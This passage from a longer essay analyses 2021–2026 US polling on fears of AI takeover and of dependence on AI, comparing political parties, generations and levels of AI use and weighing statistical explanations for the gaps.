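Questions about who should make a decision avoid some of these problems because they ask about a specific arrangement, not a feeling. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of a non-random sample of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI system make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all. Others would accept it as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

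These answers fit both fears. A person might refuse because AI could act against people, or because people would forget how to decide for themselves. They might also have neither fear and just want someone to complain to when a bank turns them down. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that human accountability and control were consistently among the main influences on opinion, in fields from health care to self-driving cars. Loss of human contact was also among the threats people mentioned most. In courts and public administration, people mostly worried about fairness, bias and accountability, and those worries don't depend on AI having goals of its own.

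People are less settled about whether they will ever trust AI with such decisions. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, down from 63% a year earlier. The share who said AI would reach that point stayed at 13%, while the share who weren't sure rose from 23% to 33%.

People can refuse to let AI make decisions and still use it. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and that daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI (48%) as adults overall (half). Some of this use isn't entirely voluntary, since 31% of employed adults said their job required it. That fits the dependence argument, which says that people keep using a technology they have doubts about because going without it has become difficult.

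Clearer Thinking's participants also worried more about society than about themselves. Among them, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves than about society. Some people may mainly fear that others will become dependent on AI, which would help explain how they can worry about dependence and still use a chatbot every day.

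### What "emphasis" can mean

If people who worry about one thing tend to worry about others, a group that scores high on fear of takeover may just be more worried in general. Suppose 60% of one party is concerned about takeover and 80% about dependence, while in the other party the figures are 40% and 60%. The first party is more worried about both, but the emphasis is the same, because dependence is 20 points ahead in each party. A poll that asked only about takeover would show the first party's higher level of concern but not the shared emphasis. To show a difference in emphasis, a survey has to ask the same people about both fears and find a larger gap between the groups on one than on the other.

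Even that comparison can mislead when nearly everyone is worried. If 95% of one group and 85% of another are concerned about dependence, the first group's figure can rise by at most five points, however strongly its members feel. Counting only those who are "very concerned" leaves more room for a difference to show.

Emphasis can also mean the fear that comes to mind first, which Pew's open-ended question measured, or the one people pick when they have to choose. Neither requires a large difference in worry. Someone who worries only slightly more about dependence than about takeover might write about dependence every time, so two groups with almost identical fears could give quite different answers.

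Emphasis is much harder to measure for one person than for a group. The obvious method is to subtract a person's rating of one fear from their rating of the other, but this removes the general worry that the two ratings share and keeps the noise in both. Annenberg's respondents gave a rough idea of how much noise to expect, since their views of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 over four months. If ratings of takeover and dependence were each that stable, and had a correlation of 0.48 with each other, the stable share of the variation in the difference would be

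(0.64 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.31

More than two-thirds of what looked like personal emphasis would then be noise or passing opinion. Using two questions to sort people into those who mainly fear takeover and those who mainly fear dependence would therefore often put them in the wrong group. Averages over hundreds of people are much more reliable because random errors mostly cancel out. Parties and generations could still differ in emphasis even if few of their members have a settled view about which danger is worse.

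## Whether political groups divide between the fears

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov found that by September 2026, concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Campaigners for each fear come from both left and right, so one wouldn't expect such a one-sided change from their arguments alone.

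### Takeover fear

The change is too large to be due to chance. Even if each YouGov survey included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, with a design effect of 1.7, sampling error would explain differences of only up to about 10 points between two groups of that size. The 19-point rise among liberals and the 17-point gap in 2026 are both well above that threshold, while the 3-point gap in 2023 is below it.

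Some of the rise could come from people changing their political label. If worried moderates started calling themselves liberals, concern among liberals would go up without anyone changing their mind about AI. But even if every newcomer was concerned and nobody left, the number of liberals would have had to grow by almost half to explain the whole rise, so relabeling probably explains only a small part of it.

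Other polls show a smaller gap. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. According to The Express Tribune, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The printed margin of error, ±2.2 points, matches a simple random sample of that size, so it seems to ignore the effect of weighting. With a more realistic margin, a gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant, which the 10-point gap still does.

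Harris and Trump voters may be closer together than liberals and conservatives because both candidates attracted moderates. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally represented among the 17% of adults who thought it "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity.

The parties already differed somewhat in the winter. When YouGov asked in February and March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. That 9-point gap is slightly larger than chance would explain in a sample of 2,177.

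The gaps between political groups are widest when pollsters ask about AI in general and count only the strongest answers. In a September poll for The Economist, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned raises the totals to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points.

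Political groups disagree less about keeping people in charge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in 10 adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This agreement may apply to both the fear of AI takeover and the fear of dependence on AI.

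### Dependence fear

Democrats worry more than Republicans about lost skills. In the summer of 2026, 46% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative effect on education and skill development over the next ten years. The 13-point gap is larger than the 7.5 points that chance could produce between the parties. This is the opposite of what we would expect if conservatives had a special fear of dependence, as the work of the Institute for Family Studies might suggest.

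Republicans weren't much more hopeful, however. Thirty-one percent expected a positive effect, compared with 26% of Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. More Republicans than Democrats expected good and bad effects to balance out (29% against 21%).

Annenberg's spring survey covered two other topics related to dependence. Among Democrats, 52% expected AI to harm mental health and well-being, compared with 46% of Republicans, a gap that could be due to chance. For the creative arts, the figures were 49% and 40%. Neither question was directly about relying on AI. Someone who expects harm to the arts may be thinking of illustrators losing work rather than people losing the ability to draw.

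Quinnipiac's March results on education are similar, with 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expecting AI to do more harm than good. If each party made up about 30% of the sample, chance could produce a gap of up to about 8.5 points, only slightly less than this 9-point gap. The parties hardly differ on some other questions about depending on AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human, 15% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats still wanted to rely on a human alone. Large majorities of both parties would refuse a job with an AI supervisor.

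Concern about relationships is also too common to be limited to one party. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 72% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June agreed that AI threatens "human connection and authentic relationships", and about a third agreed strongly. Even if half the sample were Democrats and all of them agreed, 44% of the other respondents would have had to agree to reach 72%.

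Concern about morality is the clearest exception to the general pattern. In YouGov's winter survey, 75% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were concerned about technology's effect on moral values. This concern overlaps with the conservative case against AI companions, which Grant Bailey and Michael Toscano treat as a threat to marriage. But YouGov asked about technology in general, so respondents could just as easily have been thinking of pornography or social media.

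In the table, a positive gap means that Democrats, liberals or Harris voters were more worried.

| What respondents answered | Source and date | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (by ideology) | YouGov, 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (by ideology) | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
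| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (by 2024 vote) | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| AI will harm education and skill development | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 46% | 33% | +13 |
| AI will harm the creative arts | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 49% | 40% | +9 |
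| AI will harm mental health and well-being | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| Concerned about technology's effect on moral values | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 63% | 75% | −12 |

### Do the parties emphasize different fears?

The gap between the parties doesn't seem clearly larger for one fear than for the other, as it would be if they differed in emphasis. The three takeover gaps from 2026 average 12 points, and the four gaps on AI's effects on education, the arts and mental health average about 9. But the takeover average includes YouGov's comparison of liberals with conservatives, who tend to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans. Without that comparison, the takeover average is 9.5, close to the 9.25 for the other four gaps. Averages across different pollsters and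 questions are crude, but these give no reason to call takeover the Democratic fear and dependence the Republican one.

YouGov's winter survey allows a better comparison because the same people answered about both extinction and moral values. Concern about moral values exceeded concern about extinction by 17 points among Democrats (63% against 46%) and by 38 points among Republicans (75% against 37%). This difference in emphasis is too large to be chance. But it would support the idea of a Republican fear of dependence only if worrying about moral values is close to worrying about dependence, and for many people it probably isn't. A conservative who thinks technology spreads bad values may not object to a student relying on a chatbot for algebra.

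The parties divide much more over familiar political subjects than over either fear. In the same YouGov survey, Democrats were 36 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 26 points more likely to be concerned about its effects on economic inequality and on discrimination. Annenberg's largest gap out of 13 areas was also on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to do harm, followed by jobs, at 66% and 50%. Many people seem to judge AI partly by how it affects issues their party already cares about. Neither extinction nor lost skills has been a party issue for long, which may be why the gaps on those two fears are smaller.

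### When the gap opened

Pew figures quoted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) show that from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the parties almost as close in October 2025. In its online survey of 2,519 adults, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two of five levels. Eom and colleagues call AI a "relatively nonpartisan issue".

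Signs of a split appeared soon afterward. Balara (2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI slowly, though majorities of every group wanted caution. By March, Quinnipiac had found the 21-point gap in strong concern.

The surveys differ in their questions as well as their dates, so they don't establish that the parties split that winter. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and Eom and colleagues asked for an overall rating of risk. The closest question in 2026 is Annenberg's, which asked what effect people expected AI to have on the country. In the spring, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative effect, and by the summer the gap was down to 5 points. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance could produce. So the parties may still be fairly close in their overall judgment of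 AI, while Democrats have become much more likely to express strong concern.

The rise among liberals in YouGov's surveys is harder to attribute to the form of the question, since YouGov compared the same concern at both dates. But the comparison covers only two dates, so the rise could have happened at any time between them.

### Trump's influence

An obvious explanation is cue-taking, in which people adopt the positions of their own party's leaders. In September 2026, Trump argued against an AI slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage, and he has called talk of a robot takeover a hoax. This might make Republicans who trust him worry less and Democrats who don't worry more.

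The timing counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because the parties had already diverged by March. The gap also didn't obviously widen after September. Among the strongest answers, the gap was 21 points in Quinnipiac's March poll and 24 in YouGov's September poll. On whether AI threatens humanity, it was 9 points in YouGov's winter survey and 10 in Politico's, though Politico's interviews may have come too early to capture the full effect of Trump's position. The polls also used different questions, so they could easily miss a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown.

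Republicans could have taken an earlier cue from Trump's administration, which was promoting AI long before September. A Fox News poll from April 2026 gives some support to this. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, as did 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement. The 53% includes MAGA Republicans, so the gap between them and other Republicans is larger than these figures show. If MAGA Republicans made up 60% of the party, about 47% of other Republicans viewed AI favorably, which is 10 points lower. That gap is consistent with Republicans taking cues from Trump, but in a poll of 1,001 voters, a 10-point difference between two parts of one party is at the edge of what chance could produce. People who already liked AI may also have been drawn to a president who promotes it.

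Republicans also hear conflicting views from conservatives they trust. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Trump's position may have persuaded some Republicans, but many remain unpersuaded.

Part of that difference may come from economic and geopolitical priorities rather than fear. In the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider growing the economy and competing with countries like China highly important. Someone with those priorities might accept fast development even if they fear a takeover as much as a Democrat who wants to slow it down. This helps explain why the parties disagree more about some AI policies than about the dangers.

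### The other party's president

People tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party holds the White House, and this could affect their views of AI. The dates fit this explanation quite well. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, the two parties were equally concerned a few months into Trump's second term, and by 2026 Democrats were more concerned.

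Views of the government changed in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use, while Republicans were divided. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI. That share had hardly changed since 2023, as one would expect if the parties had roughly swapped places.

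At first sight, YouGov's results on extinction don't fit, because a change of president should have reassured conservatives, and their concern stayed the same. But two changes could have canceled out. Suppose that news about AI raised everyone's concern by the same amount, *n*, and that the change of president raised liberals' concern by *p* and lowered conservatives' by as much. Then

n + p = 19

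n − p = −1

which gives *n* = 9 and *p* = 10. On these assumptions, conservatives did become more afraid because of the news, and having their own party in office offset it. It is also possible that conservatives simply didn't change. Moderates could help to decide between these accounts, because the first predicts that their concern rose by about 9 points.

General pessimism among Democrats can't fully explain the partisan differences, because it should make them more negative than Republicans about everything to a similar degree. In Annenberg's surveys, the partisan gap in expected harm ranged from 4 points on medical research to 21 on the environment. Democrats' pessimism also can't explain why Republicans worry more about moral values.

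Eom and colleagues' result also fits this explanation poorly. They found no gap between the parties when Trump had been president for almost nine months, so if opposition to him was driving the change, its effect was slow or appeared only in stronger measures of concern.

### Distrust of the people in charge

Democrats also have less faith than Republicans in the people developing AI. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 54% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 35% of Republicans said the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests. The 19-point gap between the parties is about the same size as the gap in strong concern. Only 5% of Republicans felt represented, while 56% said they didn't know enough to say.

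This explanation also accounts for independents better than party loyalty does. In the polls by Quinnipiac and YouGov that counted only the strongest concern, independents were about twice as far from Republicans as from Democrats. In Fox's April poll, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable view of AI. Independents have no party leader to follow, so perhaps the question is why Republicans are less worried than everyone else, not why Democrats are more worried.

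But distrust of AI companies can raise or lower fear of a takeover. Someone who distrusts them may think they will build something dangerous, or may dismiss their warnings as advertising. In Politico's September poll, about half of adults thought AI leaders believed their own warnings that AI could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The same month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must therefore distrust these leaders yet think their warnings are sincere.

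Some of the rise among liberals could also be fear of misuse stemming from distrust, which a question about AI ending humanity doesn't rule out. In YouGov's winter survey, 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 50% of Republicans. For the military, the figures were 47% and 77%. Some liberals may therefore have had Trump's administration in mind. Quinnipiac's September question about misuse and autonomous agents could test this if the results were broken down by party.

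Differences in familiarity with AI explain very little of the gap in concern between the parties. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used AI in the past month. Democrats claim to know more about AI, and in Quinnipiac's March poll people who claimed to know a great deal were more often very concerned. But if Democrats and Republicans who claimed the same level of knowledge were equally concerned, the gap between the parties would be only about 1.4 points, not 21.

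### Religion

Religion might make Republicans more worried about dependence. Religious leaders and some groups on the Christian right have warned about AI's effects on relationships and human freedom. Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organization, told The Washington Stand that AI raises legitimate questions about "human autonomy" and "the future of human relationships", as well as privacy, jobs and national security. He also said that AI promises "tremendous benefits".

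Little evidence suggests that such warnings have made religious voters hostile to AI. In the April Fox poll, 52% of Catholics had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. The poll came before Pope Leo XIV's encyclical in May, but more than a year after the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*. Catholics differ from other voters in age and party, so the gap may have nothing to do with their faith.

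Religion may have more influence on what Republicans worry about than on how much they worry. It could explain, for example, their greater concern about moral values. To find out, a pollster would have to compare regular churchgoers with other people in the same party, and ask about lost skills and replaced relationships separately.

### How settled the divide is

Neither party has the advantage with voters on AI that a party usually gets from making an issue its own. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, 20% thought Republicans would deal with AI better and 19% chose Democrats (Washington Times, 2026). Another 33% thought neither party was good on the issue, and 24% saw little difference between them.

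Fox's April poll also found the parties nearly level on AI, with 51% preferring Democrats and 46% Republicans, but it is much weaker evidence than NBC's poll that AI isn't a partisan issue. Almost everyone in Fox's poll chose a side, and 84% of Republicans chose their own, so a country completely polarized over AI could produce the same result. NBC let voters say they preferred neither party, and most did.

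Few voters seem to treat AI as a test of party loyalty. Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, nearly all the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction still left it out of their top two issues. People can therefore change their views on AI without feeling that they are betraying their side, but politicians could sharpen the divide if they started to campaign on it.

The reversal since 2021 is another reason to doubt that the present gap is permanent. In five years Republicans went from the more concerned party to the less concerned one, which would be surprising if fear of AI followed from deep differences between liberal and conservative values. A Democratic president who promoted AI might reverse the gap again.

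Britain would be a good place to test some of these explanations. YouGov found that Britons were also increasingly worried about AI in September 2026, so worry can rise without an unpopular Republican president. Labour, the main party of the left, is in government there. If people worry more when their opponents hold power, Conservative and Reform UK voters should have become more worried than Labour voters. If the left is quicker to fear AI and the companies behind it, Labour and Green voters should be more worried.

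## Whether generations divide between the fears

In 2023, fear that AI would end humanity differed more by age than by politics. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to have this fear, but in April YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. More recent surveys show that young adults also worry more than older adults about dependence on AI. But a 2026 poll found that older people were more worried about losing control of AI.

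### Dependence fear

In June 2025, 57% of adults under 30 were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, compared with 46% of those 65 and over. Kennedy and colleagues found wider gaps on particular abilities. 61% of the younger group and 42% of the older group expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% and 40% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The margins of error were ±4.2 points for the younger group and ±3.1 for the older group, so chance could produce a gap of about 5 points, and all three gaps are well above that.

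Older people were also more likely to say they weren't sure, which could exaggerate these gaps, because a group with more undecided members looks less worried even if those with an opinion are just as negative. But for indecision to explain the whole gap on creativity, at least 31% of older adults would have to be unsure, even if every young adult had an opinion. Only 16% of all adults were unsure on that question, so indecision probably explains only part of the gap.

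The effect is easier to measure in a Pew survey from February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report whether people expected AI to have a positive or negative effect over the next 20 years. For society, 48% of adults under 30 and 35% of those 65 and over expected a negative effect, while 8% and 21% weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure gives

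under 30: 48 / (100 − 8) ≈ 52%

65 and over: 35 / (100 − 21) ≈ 44%

The gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. On the question about AI's effect on people personally, it shrinks from 9 points to 3, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Young adults may therefore seem gloomier about their own future with AI mostly because more older people are undecided.

The original percentages better measure how many people hold a fear, since someone who is unsure doesn't clearly hold it, while the recalculated ones better show which way people with an opinion lean. Older people's views may also be less settled, because only 20% of those 65 and over had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of the young.

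In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, the age gap on education and skills is 22 points, and it falls only to 21 when unsure respondents are excluded.

In the table, a positive gap means young adults were more worried. Young adults are those aged 18 to 29, except in the last three rows, where they are 18 to 34.

| What respondents answered | Source and date | Youngest | 65 and over | Gap in points | Gap without the unsure |
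|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for society | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 48% | 35% | +13 | +8 |
| AI will be bad for them personally | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 37% | 28% | +9 | +3 |
| AI will harm education and skill development | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 51% | 29% | +22 | +21 |
| AI will harm the creative arts | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 53% | 32% | +21 | +24 |
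| AI will harm mental health and well-being | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 53% | 41% | +12 | +10 |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should address it | AIPI, June 2026 | 77% | 89% | −12 | −5 |
| Companies should prove control before building AI smarter than humans | AIPI, June 2026 | 76% | 91% | −15 | −10 |
| The most powerful AI should have an "off switch" | AIPI, June 2026 | 74% | 94% | −20 | −13 |

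### Takeover fear

The last three rows come from *AI Crosstabs*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulating AI. Older people were more worried about losing control of AI, the opposite of what YouGov found in 2023. With so many people agreeing, chance could explain a gap of only about 9 points between the youngest and oldest groups. All three gaps are larger than that, so they are statistically significant. But when people who were unsure are left out, the gap on losing control falls to 5 points, which could be due to chance.

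Responses to these statements also depend on more than fear. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI but doesn't trust Congress to help might reject the first one, and someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely might still want an off switch.

A bigger problem is that the young people in this poll were unusually relaxed about AI in general. Only 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were somewhat or mostly concerned about it, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. That same month, the Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain why the age gap was 32 points in one poll and 4 in the other. Pew draws its panel at random, whereas AIPI recruited likely voters from web panels, so Pew's figures are a better guide to young people's views. In AIPI's poll, the age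 gaps on control were smaller than the gap in general concern, which gives little reason to think young people are especially dismissive of a takeover.

Some young panelists may also have answered carelessly. When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, random answers lower the level of agreement. AIPI took attention checks into account when weighting its results, but this may not have removed the problem. Careless answers could explain the whole 20-point gap on the off switch only if about a third of the young respondents picked at random among "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". That seems too many, but a smaller number could have contributed to the gap.

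Careless answers can't explain YouGov's 2023 result. If people choose at random whether to say they are concerned, about half will appear concerned, so random answers couldn't have raised the young group's figure to 60%. The gap also appeared for only some threats. Young and old people were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons or a world war ending humanity, but the young were more concerned about AI, climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion doing so.

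The Quinnipiac University Poll found little difference between generations' levels of concern in March 2026, though it asked about AI in general rather than a takeover. The share who were very concerned was 35% among Gen Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008), 39% among both millennials (1981 to 1996) and baby boomers (1946 to 1964), and 31% among the Silent Generation (1928 to 1945).

Generations differed much more over military AI. In the same poll, 69% of Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, compared with 32% of the Silent Generation. AI surveillance for security was opposed by 58% of Gen Z and 29% of the Silent Generation. Excluding people who gave no opinion still leaves a gap of about 24 points on surveillance. These results suggest that young people may be more worried about misuse, although some may simply oppose the military's goals or distrust the people in charge.

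Young adults were clearly more afraid of extinction by AI than older adults in 2023, but it is uncertain whether they still are. YouGov's result is more than three years old, and AIPI's poll isn't strong enough to show that the gap has reversed. The evidence that young adults worry more about lost skills is more recent and more consistent.

### How young adults caught up

Young adults used to be the least wary of AI. The table shows the share of each age group who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

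| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2026, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, which brought them level with the oldest group. Most of the increase among people over 30 came before 2024, and concern among those aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023.

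In 2023, young adults were 19 points less likely than the oldest group to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but twice as likely to tell YouGov they were concerned about extinction. Both results can be true because Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, and someone excited about using AI can still fear that it will end in disaster. In Pew's survey, 17% of young adults were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

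Most of the later change must have happened within the same generation. People who were 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 in 2026, and probably just over half of them were more concerned than excited, up from 31%. Growing older can't explain much of this, since the share who were more concerned than excited in 2021 was only 3 points higher among people aged 30 to 49 than among those under 30. New adults joining the under-30 bracket after 2021 can't explain it either, as in Gallup's surveys, since about 89% of them would have had to be more concerned than excited.

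Something about these years therefore affected young adults more than others. If the cause was their stage of life, such as leaving school or looking for work, people now in their late twenties should worry less as they settle into careers, and the next young adults should be just as wary. If the cause was specific to people born around 2000, they should stay worried as they get older.

### Do people who use AI fear it more?

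Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots in 2026, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. If using AI makes people afraid of it, this difference could explain the age gaps in fear.

Changes over time don't support that explanation. From 2024 to 2026, chatbot use rose by 11 points in both of these age groups, but the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points in the younger group and didn't change in the older one. Among people aged 50 to 64, use rose by 17 points and concern fell by 9. Pew changed its question about chatbot use slightly between the two surveys, but that probably doesn't explain such different patterns.

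Heavy users also tend to be more optimistic. In Annenberg's summer survey, 31% of people who used AI many times a month or almost every day expected it to harm education and skills, compared with 42% of light users and 49% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. Adults under 30 were less likely to be heavy users (37%) than those aged 30 to 49 (46%), but more likely than those 65 and over (21%).

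These figures allow a rough test. Suppose that within each level of use, young and old people were equally likely to expect harm to education. The different mix of users would then produce these totals:

under 30: 0.15 × 49 + 0.48 × 42 + 0.37 × 31 ≈ 39%

65 and over: 0.34 × 49 + 0.45 × 42 + 0.21 × 31 ≈ 42%

On this assumption, the young would be 3 points less negative than the old. In fact they were 22 points more negative, so heavier use doesn't explain the gap and may even narrow it.

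In 2023, however, AI users seemed more fearful than non-users. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so users weren't just more worried about everything.

Age probably explains some of that 26-point gap, since frequent users tended to be young. But even if every frequent user had been under 30 and everyone who never used AI had been 65 or over, age would have produced a gap of only 30 points. Each group must have included people of many ages, so age almost certainly can't explain the whole gap.

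The difference in the questions is a better explanation. YouGov asked about one disaster, whereas Annenberg asked whether AI's effect would be good or bad on balance. People who use AI every day see what it can do for them, which makes a good overall effect seem more likely. They also see how capable it is, which may make a disaster easier to imagine. Pew also asked for an overall judgment, in its question about concern and excitement, and Kennedy and colleagues found the same pattern as Annenberg. In 2025, 42% of people who interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week.

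Results on knowledge of AI also support this explanation. People who say they know more about AI seem to be both more fearful and more enthusiastic. In late 2024, YouGov found that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 36% of all adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, half of people who claimed a great deal of knowledge were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those claiming a great deal of knowledge were also more likely to be very or somewhat excited, by 44% to 12%.

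The kind of person who avoids AI has probably changed as well. In April 2023, many people hadn't used a chatbot because they had barely heard of one. By 2026, nonusers were more likely to have decided against AI, perhaps out of dislike or fear. The link between using AI and expecting less harm could therefore exist partly because worried people stay away. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to ask about extinction and AI's overall effect in the same survey, then follow people as they start or stop using AI.

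Knowledge doesn't explain the similar levels of concern across generations either. Gen Z claimed to know much more about AI than baby boomers did. If people with the same knowledge were equally concerned whatever their generation, about 40% of Gen Z and 35% of boomers would have been very concerned in Quinnipiac's March poll. The actual figures were 35% and 39%, so Gen Z was somewhat less concerned than expected for its level of knowledge.

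How people use a chatbot may matter more than how often they use it. Gottfried and colleagues asked people how chatbots affected their creativity. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots helped it and 20% said they hurt it. Among those 65 and over, the figures were 10% and 2%, but most people that age didn't use chatbots. Counting only users, about 30% of those under 30 and 9% of those 65 and over said chatbots hurt their creativity. Some young adults may therefore fear dependence because of something they have noticed in themselves.

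Young adults' fear that AI will damage relationships is harder to trace to experience. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support (20%, compared with 2% of those 65 and over), but views on how chatbots affected people's own relationships differed little by age. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the survey, only 7% of all adults said chatbots hurt their relationships and 6% said they helped. Young adults who expect AI to damage relationships may mostly be thinking of other people, or of what AI will become.

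### School and first jobs

In Annenberg's summer survey, the share expecting harm to education and skills was 51% among people under 30, 44% among those aged 30 to 49, 37% among those aged 50 to 64 and 29% among the oldest. Young adults are more likely than others to be in school or to have left it recently, so some of their concern may come from watching classmates hand in essays written by a chatbot. Concern doesn't drop suddenly after the age when most people finish studying, which suggests that being a student is only part of the explanation, though many people in their thirties and forties have children in school, and this might keep their concern high.

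Job prospects may be a more important reason for young people's changing views of AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% of Gen Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation.

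However, young workers don't seem especially afraid of losing the jobs they have. In Annenberg's spring survey, about a third of working adults under 30 worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with almost half of those aged 30 to 49. Perhaps young people worry more about getting a good job than about keeping one. Annenberg's question wouldn't detect that worry in a student who hadn't started looking for work, or in someone who took a shop job after failing to find an office job.

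Young people could also be blaming AI for a weak job market that has other causes. Axios reports in *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) that research finds AI job losses are much rarer than people think. It adds that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff may be reducing hiring of young office workers. Even if AI isn't the main cause, believing that it is could make young people more hostile to it.

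Fear about jobs is distinct from fear of dependence on AI, but could lead to it. A graduate who thinks employers will use AI instead of training beginners has reason to fear that people will stop learning the skills beginners used to be taught. This resembles the "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Surveys would need to ask the same young people about both fears to show whether they connect them.

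### General pessimism and party

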